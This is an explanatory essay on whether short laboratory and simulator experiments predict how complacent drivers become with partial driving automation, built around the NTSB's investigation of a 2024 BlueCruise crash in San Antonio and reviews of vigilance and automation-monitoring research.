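# Can laboratory experiments on monitoring automation predict how complacent drivers become in everyday use?

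## What drivers must do when the car steers itself, and what it means to predict complacency

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road and is responsible for the driving. Carmakers sell it under names such as Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Most of what psychologists know about how people monitor these systems comes from laboratory and simulator sessions lasting minutes to hours. Owners use the systems for months and years, and researchers disagree about how well these short sessions predict what owners do.

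A crash in Texas illustrates the behaviour at issue. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise active in hands-free mode. At 74.7 mph (120 km/h), it hit the back of a stationary Honda CR-V in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the Ford's data recorders. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

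The driver had time to act. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it. A camera on the Ford's steering column showed that in the last five seconds the Ford driver spent four seconds looking at the console screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and one second looking at the road, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had also alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, for looking away for at least five continuous seconds. The NTSB calculated from these records that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

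The agency gave the probable cause as distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It also blamed the car's failure to detect the Honda, as well as the position of the Honda, whose driver was heavily intoxicated and may have stopped there for that reason. The distraction is well documented, but the overreliance is inferred from the Ford driver's glances, the two alerts and his familiarity with the car, which he had bought new and which had covered 11,970 miles. NTSB investigators never interviewed him, and he told Ford that he had been paying attention. People also look too long at navigation screens in cars they steer themselves, so one crash is not enough to tell how much the automation added. That requires comparing driving with and without it across many drivers.

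### Why only Level 2 requires constant monitoring

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that US regulators have adopted, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The two relevant here are Level 2 (partial driving automation), the kind in the San Antonio crash, and Level 3 (conditional driving automation). A Level 3 system drives by itself within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

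The driver's duties differ between Level 2 and Level 3. According to a chart from SAE International (2021), drivers must constantly supervise a Level 2 feature and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, while with a Level 3 feature they must drive when the feature requests it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, summarizes the driver's role at Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" in *Levels of Automation*.

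The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road because the system recognises and responds to only some events, and it cannot warn of an obstacle that it has not recognised. Ford designed the cruise control in the San Antonio car, for example, not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless braking is itself dangerous. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but the NTSB noted that it did not mention this gap. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, and Ford did not expect it to react reliably to a stopped car at that speed at night. On a road with a 70 mph limit, avoiding a stopped car therefore depended mainly on the driver seeing it.

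At Level 3 the system also monitors the road. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, it performs the whole driving task while active, and the driver is expected to respond to a request to intervene. The Alliance, a carmakers' association, says elsewhere that some Level 3 features may let the driver send emails, read or watch a video while staying available to resume control, and it counts this among the benefits. Reading is therefore an intended use of the system at Level 3 but a failure to do the driver's job at Level 2. BlueCruise is still Level 2 in hands-free mode, because the driver must keep watching the road.

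Research papers do not always distinguish between the levels of automation. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of experiments on attention in automated cars, uses "partially automated driving" for Levels 1, 2 and 3 together. This matters when interpreting results, because an experiment in which drivers wait for the car to tell them to take over is useful for studying Level 3, but does not measure how well the same people would have watched the road if the car were not going to alert them.

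### Complacency, trust and silent failures

Monitoring means watching the road and the system to notice when the driver must act. A driver is complacent when they monitor an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and so miss its failures or notice them late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a person oversees an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Classic laboratory experiments produced this pattern when the automation was highly and constantly reliable and people had other tasks to do at the same time.

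The "proper standard" in the definition is hard to set because no driver can watch the road without interruption, and researchers disagree about how much checking is enough. They also dispute whether a driver can be complacent on a drive where nothing goes wrong. For example, the San Antonio driver's glances would have been just as short on an empty road, but nobody would have investigated them.

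Trust and reliance are easy to confuse with complacency. Trust is the driver's belief that the system will do what is needed, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the driver actually leaves to the system, and it can be seen in behaviour. The two often rise and fall together, but Merritt and colleagues point out that other demands can pull attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of where the driver looked. For example, a driver lost in a strange city may have little faith in the car's steering and still study the map.

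In a takeover, the driver resumes control, whether or not the car has asked for it. At a system limit, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and alerts the driver, who only has to notice the alert and respond in time. In a silent failure, the system handles a situation wrongly but still shows that it is active and gives no warning, so drivers will notice the failure only if they are already watching the road.

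Both sorts of demand arose on the San Antonio trip. During a ten-minute stretch that ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise changed twice from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert. Each time, the driver had his hands on the wheel within two seconds. As the car later approached the Honda, BlueCruise held its speed and lane, and no surviving record shows a warning about the obstacle. The module that would have logged a collision warning stored nothing from the crash, and the driver recalled no alert. His reactions to the hands-on alerts alone would make him look like a responsive driver, and an experiment that tests people only with announced limits could overrate them in the same way.

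A driver monitoring system checks the driver's hands or gaze and prompts an inattentive driver. These systems matter for prediction because they change how people behave in everyday use and researchers may use their data. Their measure of attention can be crude. Ford's system raised an alert after the driver looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore classed the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds of the trip. When NTSB investigators tested the same model with a phone held on top of the steering wheel, the system recorded a driver looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

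### Three time scales

Monitoring can deteriorate over very different timescales, and the claim that "drivers become complacent" often leaves the timescale unspecified.

Within a single drive, the relevant process is the vigilance decrement, in which people miss a rare signal more often the longer they watch for it. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s in research on radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes of a watch, after which performance stays roughly level for another 30 to 90 minutes. A motorway drive under partial automation creates the conditions for it, because the task is long, monotonous and undemanding, and the driver rarely has to act. Even a driver who distrusts the system can suffer from it, since it does not depend on any belief about the car.

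Over the first drives, the driver can also learn what the system handles and grow more comfortable with it, and may begin to do other things at the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, looked for such a change by lending Volvos with Pilot Assist to 29 people for four weeks and comparing the first two weeks with the last two.

Over months of ownership, the behaviours a driver picked up in the early weeks may become habits, grow, or fade after a fright. Researchers use the term behavioural adaptation for changes in driving that develop with repeated use of a system and that its designers did not intend. The term covers both the early weeks and the later months, so a four-week trial in a borrowed car can capture the start of adaptation but not its eventual outcome.

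A one-hour experiment is about the right length to measure the decline within one drive, since the experiments that *Underload on the Road* lists used drives of 2 to 60 minutes. For a newcomer to the system, that hour is also part of the first drive, so it may capture the start of the learning. It cannot capture change from one drive to the next or over months. Recruiting experienced owners helps only in part, because the experiment shows their behavior after their habits have formed, with no record of how they behaved when the car was new to them.

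The San Antonio crash fits more than one of these accounts. It happened in the 26th minute of the drive, late enough for a vigilance decrement, although the driver had switched several times between manual and assisted driving, so he had not been monitoring continuously. He also owned the car and had driven it thousands of miles. There was no evidence of fatigue. The NTSB's word "overreliance" suggests that the behavior was learned, but settling the question would require comparing how he watched the road before the crash with how he watched it when he first owned the car, and the recorders held no data from that earlier period.

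### What a laboratory study might predict

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, settings, systems and lengths of time. A result can hold across some of these but not others, so whether laboratory experiments predict complacency is a separate question for each.

Suppose that in a one-hour simulator session, drivers look away from the road 20% of the time with automation and 15% without it. A researcher could draw three separate predictions from this. The first is that owners will also look away more with the automation on than off. The second is that the gap in everyday use will be about five percentage points, and that it will be there from the first week or open up after some stated period. The third is that the people who looked away most in the simulator will also look away most in their own cars. The direction could be right even if the everyday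 gap turned out to be 25 points. The average gap could also be right even if the simulator results identified the wrong drivers, because an average doesn't show which drivers are above or below it.

Each prediction also needs its own evidence. To check the direction of the effect, researchers must compare assisted with manual driving on real roads. To check its size and timing, they must measure drivers repeatedly over a long period. To check whether the session correctly identified which drivers become complacent, they must follow the same people from the laboratory into their own cars.

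In the Volvo trial, which used one model of car, a forecast of more distraction with Pilot Assist would have been right, but no single forecast of when it would appear would have fitted all three groups. In the last two weeks, participants were more likely to handle a phone or another object, or to take both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In two groups this behaviour became more common between the first half of the trial and the second, while in the third it was common from the start. The third group drove after two software updates, and its training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas the other groups had heard more about its limits. With only nine or ten people in each group, Reagan and colleagues could not establish whether the updates, the training or differences between the drivers mattered.

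To predict who will become complacent, psychologists have tried to measure a general tendency they call complacency potential. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire items and gave them to 475 people online. The items fell into two scales, and the one on attitudes to monitoring correlated with how often respondents said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. The correlation was 0.42 in size, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation between people. That is a respectable start for a short questionnaire, but both measures were self-reported. Merritt and colleagues wrote that tracking people's eyes as they monitor a system would be a stronger test, which they left to later work.

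The three main views on laboratory evidence concern different items on this list. Those who think laboratory findings carry over to the road mainly defend the direction of the effect. Critics who find the experiments misleading about everyday driving object mainly to the size of the effect, though some of their objections also apply to its direction. The third view, that complacency is learned with repeated use, is about timing. It is compatible with a laboratory result that has the direction right but was measured too early to show the full effect. Someone could hold any of these views and still doubt that an hour in a simulator can identify which owners will stop watching the road.

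## The view that laboratory findings carry over to the road

Researchers who expect laboratory results to hold on the road argue that people can watch only a few things closely at a time and tend to stop watching things that never seem to need it. This is as true of drivers as of laboratory participants, so the same lapses in monitoring should appear in both. Most of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits, because pilots were supervising autopilots decades before drivers could buy a car that steered itself.

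### How reliable automation draws attention away

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave this view its fullest statement. Their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

On this view, a driver whose car steered and kept its speed correctly on a motorway would find nothing to do each time they looked at the road. Looking at a message, a map or a child in the back seat would be more rewarding, so the driver would do it a little more often and for a little longer, and check the road less frequently. This would have no visible consequence until the system made an error between two checks, which the driver would notice late or miss altogether.

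A simplified case shows how much the time between checks matters. Suppose the driver glances briefly at the road at regular intervals, and a stopped car comes into view at a random moment. If the driver glances every two seconds, they see the car one second late on average and two seconds late at worst. If they glance every eight seconds, the average delay is four seconds and the worst is eight. The Honda in the San Antonio crash was in view for about 12 seconds, so an eight-second delay would have left the driver four seconds to recognise that it was stationary and then brake or steer.

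On this account, a driver can become complacent without believing that the system is infallible. Each decision to look elsewhere is reasonable on its own, because checking takes effort and almost always turns up nothing. This is why Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention, and why they conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They found complacency in experts as well as novices.

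A 2013 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies from aviation, process control and other supervisory work. More automation improved people's routine performance but left them less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. If the pattern holds for both pilots and plant operators, holders of this view see no reason why it would not hold for drivers.

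*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also offers some theoretical support. It describes a computer model of human performance built from simple connected units. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the influence of varying reliability and of task complexity, and the benefit of handing control back to the person from time to time. Because a single model can produce all of these effects, it is more plausible that they share a cause. The model is weaker evidence about driving, because the findings it reproduces come from the laboratory.

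### What the flight simulations found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

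The researchers defined the automation's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants in the constant condition were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those in the variable condition.

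Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the monitoring task with no other tasks. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This rules out the explanation that the failures were simply hard to see. People missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

The comparison was between constant and variable reliability, so it does not by itself show that people monitor less as automation improves. Other experiments provide more direct evidence. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, psychologists at Banaras Hindu University in India, trained 120 non-pilots for 30 or 60 minutes and then had them look for automation malfunctions in a flight simulation. Complacency was greater when reliability was constantly high.

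The automation in the 1993 experiment also failed repeatedly, which regularly reminded participants that it needed watching. Drivers get few such reminders. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore let the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late. This result connects complacency with the vigilance decrement, since a person who has watched a faultless system for longer has had more time to tire of watching and to turn their attention elsewhere.

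Experiments with a single failure are closer to everyday driving, but they yield little data. Each participant either catches the failure or misses it, and the researcher cannot tell a careful monitor from someone who happened to glance at the right display. If 15 of 20 people catch an early failure and 10 of 20 catch a late one, the difference of five people could easily be due to chance. Researchers can get more precise estimates by adding failures, but participants will then expect them.

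Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised the automation's reliability to levels they considered realistic. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. These reliability levels severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. They also did worse on the more mentally demanding monitoring tasks.

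The most important finding for car owners is that participants' monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, reports two studies with much the same design. It found that this decline continued for highly reliable systems and also occurred on the demanding tasks. If people learned from practice how closely such a system needs watching, their monitoring should have levelled off or improved. However, participants had only three laboratory sessions, which is about as much experience as an owner gets in the first week.

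Bailey also found that people who reported trusting automation more, being more confident in it and using it more often monitored less well overall. This fits the attention account, since a person who expects no failures has less reason to check. It also fits a simpler explanation, in which trust alone makes people stop looking and competing tasks matter less. The 1993 experiment counts against the simpler explanation, because participants with no other task monitored equally well whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

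The effect of reliability does not appear in every experiment. In one, people monitoring three automated displays detected roughly the same share of failures at each level of reliability, although they did worse under a high workload. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of competing work than for the claim that people monitor less with each improvement in reliability.

### Hazard detection in simulated cars

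Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether watching a road through a windscreen produces the same decline as watching a row of aircraft gauges, which looks very different. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and looked out for hazards. During the drive, their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. The sample was small, with 22 participants according to the table of experiments in *Underload on the Road*.

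The same team repeated the procedure with 60 students, changing only how often cars appeared and how predictable their position was. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog, passing cars stopped at junctions. Most had stopped safely, but about one in twenty stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Each car was visible for about a third of a second.

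Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, and did not change significantly after that. Older vigilance research found much the same early drop. Participants detected fewer hazards when cars appeared every two seconds than when they appeared every four, and fewer when they could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. The detection rate fell by 20% from the first period to the last in the hardest condition, and by 6% in the easiest. But with 15 people in each condition, the researchers could not show that the decline was steeper in the harder ones.

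People may detect fewer hazards because they have become worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, or because they have become more reluctant to press the button. Greater reluctance reduces false alarms as well as hits, so researchers use signal detection theory, which combines the two measures, to separate it from a real loss of sensitivity. The students became both more reluctant to respond and less sensitive to the difference between dangerous and safe cars. The practice drive may have caused some of the reluctance, because 10% of the cars in it were dangerous and participants may have begun the main drive expecting more hazards than it contained. That would not explain their loss of sensitivity.

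Neither experiment compared automated with manual driving, so the decline could have come from any long, dull drive. The team later made that comparison, as Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) describe in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*. People who steered the simulated car themselves performed the detection task equally well throughout. Those with partial automation raised more false alarms over time and became worse at distinguishing hazards from harmless cars. The results for false alarms differed across the three studies, since they had been stable in the first experiment and had fallen in the second. But in all three, people using automation got worse at picking out hazards as the drive went on, and the third study suggests that the automation contributes to this.

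These results seem to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitor very efficiently when they have nothing else to do. Greenlee's participants also had nothing else to do, since the team had taken away the students' phones and watches and the car needed no steering. The difficulty of the task is a likely reason for the difference. Participants had a third of a second to judge, in fog, whether a car's nose was over a line, so anyone who stopped paying attention for a moment would miss the car.

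The two lines of research therefore describe different ways of missing a silent failure. People in the flight simulations missed failures while attending to other work, whereas people in the simulated cars became less able to detect what was in front of them even though they were trying to watch the road. Both problems could affect the same motorway driver. Someone who puts the phone away and watches conscientiously avoids the problem Parasuraman described but can still have the one Greenlee's team measured.

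Researchers also disagree about why monitoring becomes harder. Greenlee and his colleagues argue for overload, meaning that sustained monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. *Underload on the Road* favours the opposite account, in which a driver with too little to do becomes less alert or starts to daydream. Drivers in several of the experiments it covers reported a lower workload after automated driving than after manual driving, whereas Greenlee's participants rated their workload as high. Greenlee's hazard task probably explains much of that difference, since few motorway drivers have to judge a new car every two or four seconds. Both accounts predict that monitoring will decline with time, but they imply different remedies, because giving drivers more to do would help those who are bored and harm those who are overloaded.

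The cockpit experiments also differ from everyday driving in that the researchers assigned Parasuraman's participants their competing tasks. Jalal Eddine and colleagues studied what drivers do when nobody gives them a second task. They had 27 students and staff at a Canadian university drive a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation. Participants wore an eye tracker and passed ten roadside billboards in each drive. The researchers told them to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards' logos afterwards.

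With the automation on, participants were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later. This supports the step in the attention account in which other things draw the driver's attention away, and it suggests that automation frees attention that drivers then give to whatever is around them. The experiment included no hazards, so it does not show that anyone would have missed one. Participants also looked at the billboards less towards the end of the automated drive, which does not suggest that they sought distraction more and more as the drive went on.

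Drivers can fail to respond even when they are watching the road. In test-track experiments in Sweden, a Volvo with highly reliable automation followed another car for half an hour, until the car ahead swerved to reveal a dummy car or a rubbish bag in the lane. For some drivers, the Volvo had also drifted out of its lane once, about halfway through. Of the 76 drivers who had to act for themselves, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though they had instructions to supervise the car. They seem to have expected the automation to deal with it. The result supports the claim that reliable automation makes drivers slow to intervene, but less frequent checking cannot be the reason in these cases.

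### What the view predicts for everyday use

If the laboratory mechanism operates on the road, owners should monitor less as their cars improve. A driver has to watch a system that drifts out of its lane every few minutes, but has little reason to watch one that goes for weeks without an error. Better automation would still prevent many crashes by making fewer mistakes, but drivers would be less prepared for the mistakes that remained. A carmaker therefore could not assume that halving failures would halve the crashes they cause.

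The attention account predicts that drivers will monitor automation less well, and so miss silent failures, when they are also using a phone, looking at a navigation screen or talking. Of the account's predictions, this one has the strongest experimental support. The San Antonio driver fits the description. The account also depends on the claim that automation leads people to do these things more often or for longer than they would when driving manually.

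The attention account predicts that people who have owned their cars for several months will still monitor the automation poorly, and the sessions run by Bailey and Scerbo suggest that they may do so worse than newcomers. Field trials in which drivers became more distracted over several weeks are consistent with this. Telling drivers to stay attentive should also have limited effect, because complacency does not come from ignorance of the rules. The drivers in Jalal Eddine's simulator knew that they were supposed to supervise the car, and still gave more attention to billboards.

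Holders of this view generally expect drivers to be more complacent on the road than in the laboratory, mainly because real failures are much rarer. In the experiment with 60 students, a dangerous car appeared on average every 75 seconds in the slower condition. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one advanced automated vehicle on public roads, whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph that is once every two and a half to four hours, and the students would have met well over a hundred hazards in that time. If people miss failures that they have been told to expect every minute or two, they should be even more likely to miss one that comes after an uneventful month.

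When failures are rare, drivers also get little correction. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had people run a simulated control task with an aid that identified faults. The groups differed in how long they worked with the aid before it failed, and in whether that failure was their first or second. Failures affected participants more strongly than the aid's successes did. An owner whose car makes no noticeable error for months does not get that correction. The laboratory also removes the temptations of a private car, where the phone is within reach and no experimenter is watching.

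Handing control back to people at intervals reduces complacency in the laboratory. On ordinary trips, like the one in San Antonio, drivers often take back control at junctions, in roadworks and wherever the system switches itself off. If these brief spells of manual control restore monitoring on the road too, then even on the attention account a typical trip may produce less complacency than an unbroken 40 minutes in a simulator. The laboratory results would then apply best to long motorway journeys, which have few interruptions.

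### The step from hours to months

The predictions about owners go beyond what these experiments measured. Participants in the 1993 study spent two hours in total with the simulation, and Greenlee's drivers spent 40 minutes. An owner who uses partial automation for half an hour each working day will accumulate about 120 hours in a year, sixty times the exposure in the longest of these experiments. To predict owners' behavior from these results, researchers have to assume something about how monitoring changes over the additional hours.

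The vigilance decrement is little help in predicting how drivers change over months of use, because people can recover from it by resting. A driver who loses concentration after 15 minutes on Monday may start fresh on Tuesday and lose it again after 15 minutes. Over a year, that would produce the same decline on many drives but no trend from month to month. Greenlee's results could therefore be as accurate for the hundredth drive as for the first without showing whether owners become worse monitors over time.

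How drivers divide their attention between the road and other things is more likely to change over the long term, because it depends on what they have learned about the system. Bailey and Scerbo saw monitoring decline with experience over three sessions. Those sessions would look much the same whether the decline then continued for months, stopped after a few drives once the driver had settled on a level of checking that seemed adequate, or reversed after a near miss.

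The best evidence for this view from people with long experience is the finding that experts are complacent too. They have had years to learn better habits, so their complacency suggests that time does not remove it. But their experience may be with the job rather than the particular automation in the experiment, and a single test cannot show whether their monitoring declined over those years or was always at that level. The finding supports a forecast that owners will still miss failures after a year, but gives no basis for estimating how many more they will miss than in their first week.

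## The view that laboratory findings mislead about everyday driving

Sceptics doubt that someone following an experimenter's instructions to sit and watch for signals is doing the same thing as someone driving home from work. If the experimental setup causes much of the lapse in attention, a longer experiment will not predict everyday driving any better, even if it lasts for months, as car ownership does.

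### The dispute over vigilance experiments

Psychologists were arguing about whether laboratory studies of monitoring apply to real work long before cars could steer themselves. In Norman Mackworth's original experiments, people watched a clock hand for occasional movements of a particular size, and many later experiments used equally simple tasks. Elliott, one of the first critics, noted that researchers had never found the typical decline in performance in close simulations of radar search or of asdic, an early form of sonar. Performance sometimes worsened slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not. Other critics added that real operators scan several displays for signals that are easy to see and last a long time, then make complicated decisions about them. Kibler and Chapanis concluded that laboratory studies of vigilance had little or no practical value.

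Elliott's evidence also came from simulations, although they were closer to the real job. Other researchers have observed a decline among people watching for aircraft entering a designated airspace and among people monitoring sonar. So the decline does occur in realistic work, but it seems to occur less consistently there than in simple laboratory tasks.

Hancock (2013) goes further in *In search of vigilance*, arguing that people who are made to keep watch detect fewer signals because they sensibly reduce their effort to suit poor conditions they did not choose, not because they have lost any capacity. He thinks long watches are stressful partly because an outside authority requires people to keep attending. He calls the decline in detection a form of iatrogenic disease, meaning an illness caused by medical treatment, and holds the designers of the work responsible for it.

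*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, treats the decline in detection as well established. It reproduces results from three laboratories in which participants watched for about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from nearly 85% to about 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The cause of the decline is still in dispute. Observers may lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to respond, and they may also stop attending for part of the watch, by looking away or daydreaming.

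Researchers have trouble identifying this last possibility. When someone stops responding for a while, both hits and false alarms fall, so in the data the lapse looks like a mixture of lost sensitivity and greater reluctance to respond. Greenlee's 60 students, who watched for badly parked cars in a simulator, showed that mixture. Some of them may have stopped watching for a while without losing any ability to tell a dangerous car from a safe one.

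The distinction matters because a loss of capacity would also affect people when they drive, whereas a withdrawal of effort depends on the task they are given and what else they could be doing. However, the driver of a Level 2 car is in much the same position as the people Hancock describes, since both are required to keep watching. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the usual explanation of the decline than to doubt the forecast that drivers will stop watching.

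### How far the experimental tasks differ from driving

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, checked whether experiments on drivers' vigilance resemble the classic vigilance experiments. They took the most cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s and extracted 18 features of the situations in which vigilance declines over time. These include an isolated observer, rare and unpredictable signals, a long and monotonous task, and no feedback on performance. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving and vigilance.

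In 39 of the tasks, both the signal and the response belonged to ordinary driving, such as noticing that the car has drifted and steering it back. In the other 30, at least one did not, as when drivers pressed a button on their thumb whenever they heard a tone. On average, the driving tasks had 36% of the classic features and the non-driving tasks had 64%. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the well-known decrement overlaps little with what researchers test in drivers.

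Poor reporting accounts for much of that gap. Publications on driving tasks often left out details the Delft team needed, so the team could not rate 46% of the features for those tasks. Where it could, it found the classic feature in 256 of 379 cases (68%) for driving tasks and 345 of 469 (74%) for the others. Publications stated a signal rate for only eight of the 39 driving tasks, and those rates ranged from about five to 1,560 an hour. The review is better evidence that researchers have not specified what drivers should be vigilant for than that driving is nothing like a vigilance task.

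Simulator and road tasks differed more clearly. Of the driving tasks, 27 took place in simulators, 11 on real roads and one with video. Participants had to hold a fixed position in the lane in 17 of the 27 simulator tasks, but in only four of the 11 road tasks. Researchers told people to drive normally, or according to the law or convention, in six of the road tasks and four of the simulator tasks. Other traffic was present in ten of the road tasks and 13 of the simulator tasks. In one of the experiments closest to the classic studies, taxi drivers sat in their own parked taxis, watched a simulated road on a laptop, and braked for a pedestrian or a red light.

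Of the 23 signals that researchers specified, 12 were the driver's own deviations from a set lane position or speed. A partially automated car controls lane position and speed itself, so experiments using those signals show little about how well people supervise it. Drivers of such a car need to notice obstacles and other vehicles, but only nine of the 23 signals came from these.

The mismatch that Cabrall and colleagues found between driving and vigilance tasks is a stronger objection to applying vigilance research to manual driving than to applying it to partial automation. In the same review, they estimated that waiting for a car to request a takeover might share about 83% of the classic features of a vigilance task, more than any task they had rated. They based this on one simulator experiment that had half the features, and added others that they considered likely in such situations.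 The estimate concerns drivers who get an alert, as at Level 3, but the same reasoning applies to Level 2, because automation removes the steering and speed control that made driving unlike a vigilance task and leaves the driver waiting for something rare.

### Whether each difference overstates or understates complacency

A difference between the laboratory and the road matters only if it changes how well people monitor the automation, and it can make their monitoring better or worse.

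Everyone in an experiment's automation group must use the automation until the session ends, whereas owners decide whether to use it and on which roads. If Hancock is right that people withdraw effort from tasks imposed on them, attention should fall faster in the laboratory than in everyday driving. But owners who distrust the system may leave it off, so the most trusting owners will probably account for most of the hours driven with it. Bailey found that people who trusted automation more monitored it less well. A laboratory sample that includes reluctant users should therefore understate complacency per hour of use.

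Drivers have a stronger reason to watch the road on a motorway than in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, so laboratory experiments should overstate their lapses. The absence of danger may affect the general level of attention more than the decline over time. In an experiment on sustained attention, rewarding participants improved their overall performance but did not change the decline. Mackworth likewise found that urging people to be especially attentive did not prevent the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*. Rewards and encouragement are weak substitutes for danger, though, and an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for months may also no longer feel in any danger.

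An experimenter's presence should instead make the laboratory understate complacency. Participants know that someone is recording what they do, so few are likely to start texting. Researchers could remove the experimenter by running vigilance tasks online, but they would lose control of other conditions. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) points out that online participants have screens of different sizes and brightness, and that screen size, noise and heat all affect performance. If people did worse at home, researchers could not attribute the difference to the experimenter's absence alone.

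Most participants are also new to the system. Many will watch it closely out of caution or curiosity, so laboratory experiments should understate how often experienced owners look away. But looking away more is not always complacency. An owner who has learned that the car handles gentle bends well but is unreliable at motorway exits can watch more closely at the exits, which a newcomer cannot know to do. Experiments may then overstate how many failures an experienced driver would miss for a given amount of looking away. Experience may also have less effect than either argument implies, since one field study found no change over twelve weeks.

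Signals in laboratory tasks are too frequent, which is the main reason defenders of laboratory research expect it to understate complacency. According to Grier (2003), the signals that participants must catch typically make up 2% to 5% of the events in a laboratory task, and the share may be lower in real work. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied this share between 2% and 36%, and people detected a smaller proportion of the signals when they were rarer.

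Second, laboratory signals are often harder to see than real hazards. Greenlee's students saw each car only for an instant, whereas the San Antonio driver had ample time to see the stopped Honda. A driver whose attention lapsed for two seconds could easily miss a car that appeared for an instant but still have plenty of time to see the Honda. Experiments that use brief, faint signals should therefore overstate the share of hazards that drivers miss.

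The sceptics' best point is perhaps that drivers are free to stop. Cabrall and colleagues note that simulator studies seldom let people end a vigilance task, or vary their effort, at will. A tired driver can take back the steering or pull in at a service station. In early experiments, Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour rest could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, and Jenkins found in 1958 that a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it.

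Laboratory experiments should therefore overstate the decline in attention for drivers who notice it and switch the system off. Other drivers may switch the system on because they are tired or want to answer a message. For them, a session with rested participants and no phones would understate complacency. Researchers cannot learn which group is larger from experiments in which they decide when the system is on.

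The sceptics therefore have good reason to reject a laboratory percentage as a forecast for everyday driving, but they lack good reason to assume that the true figure is lower. No single correction would suit every driver.

### Rail signallers and real automation

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied railway signallers, who supervise automation for a living. Parts of the British railway have used Automated Route Setting for several decades. The system sets routes for timetabled trains and decides which goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect it to make a poor choice. They can force or block a single decision and leave the system running, whereas the automation in most laboratory studies is either on or off.

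The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of the system. During each 90-minute observation, from 4.30 to 6 p.m., a researcher noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The main categories were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and "quiet time", which covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. The signaller then rated 19 statements about the system, one of which was that he trusted it.

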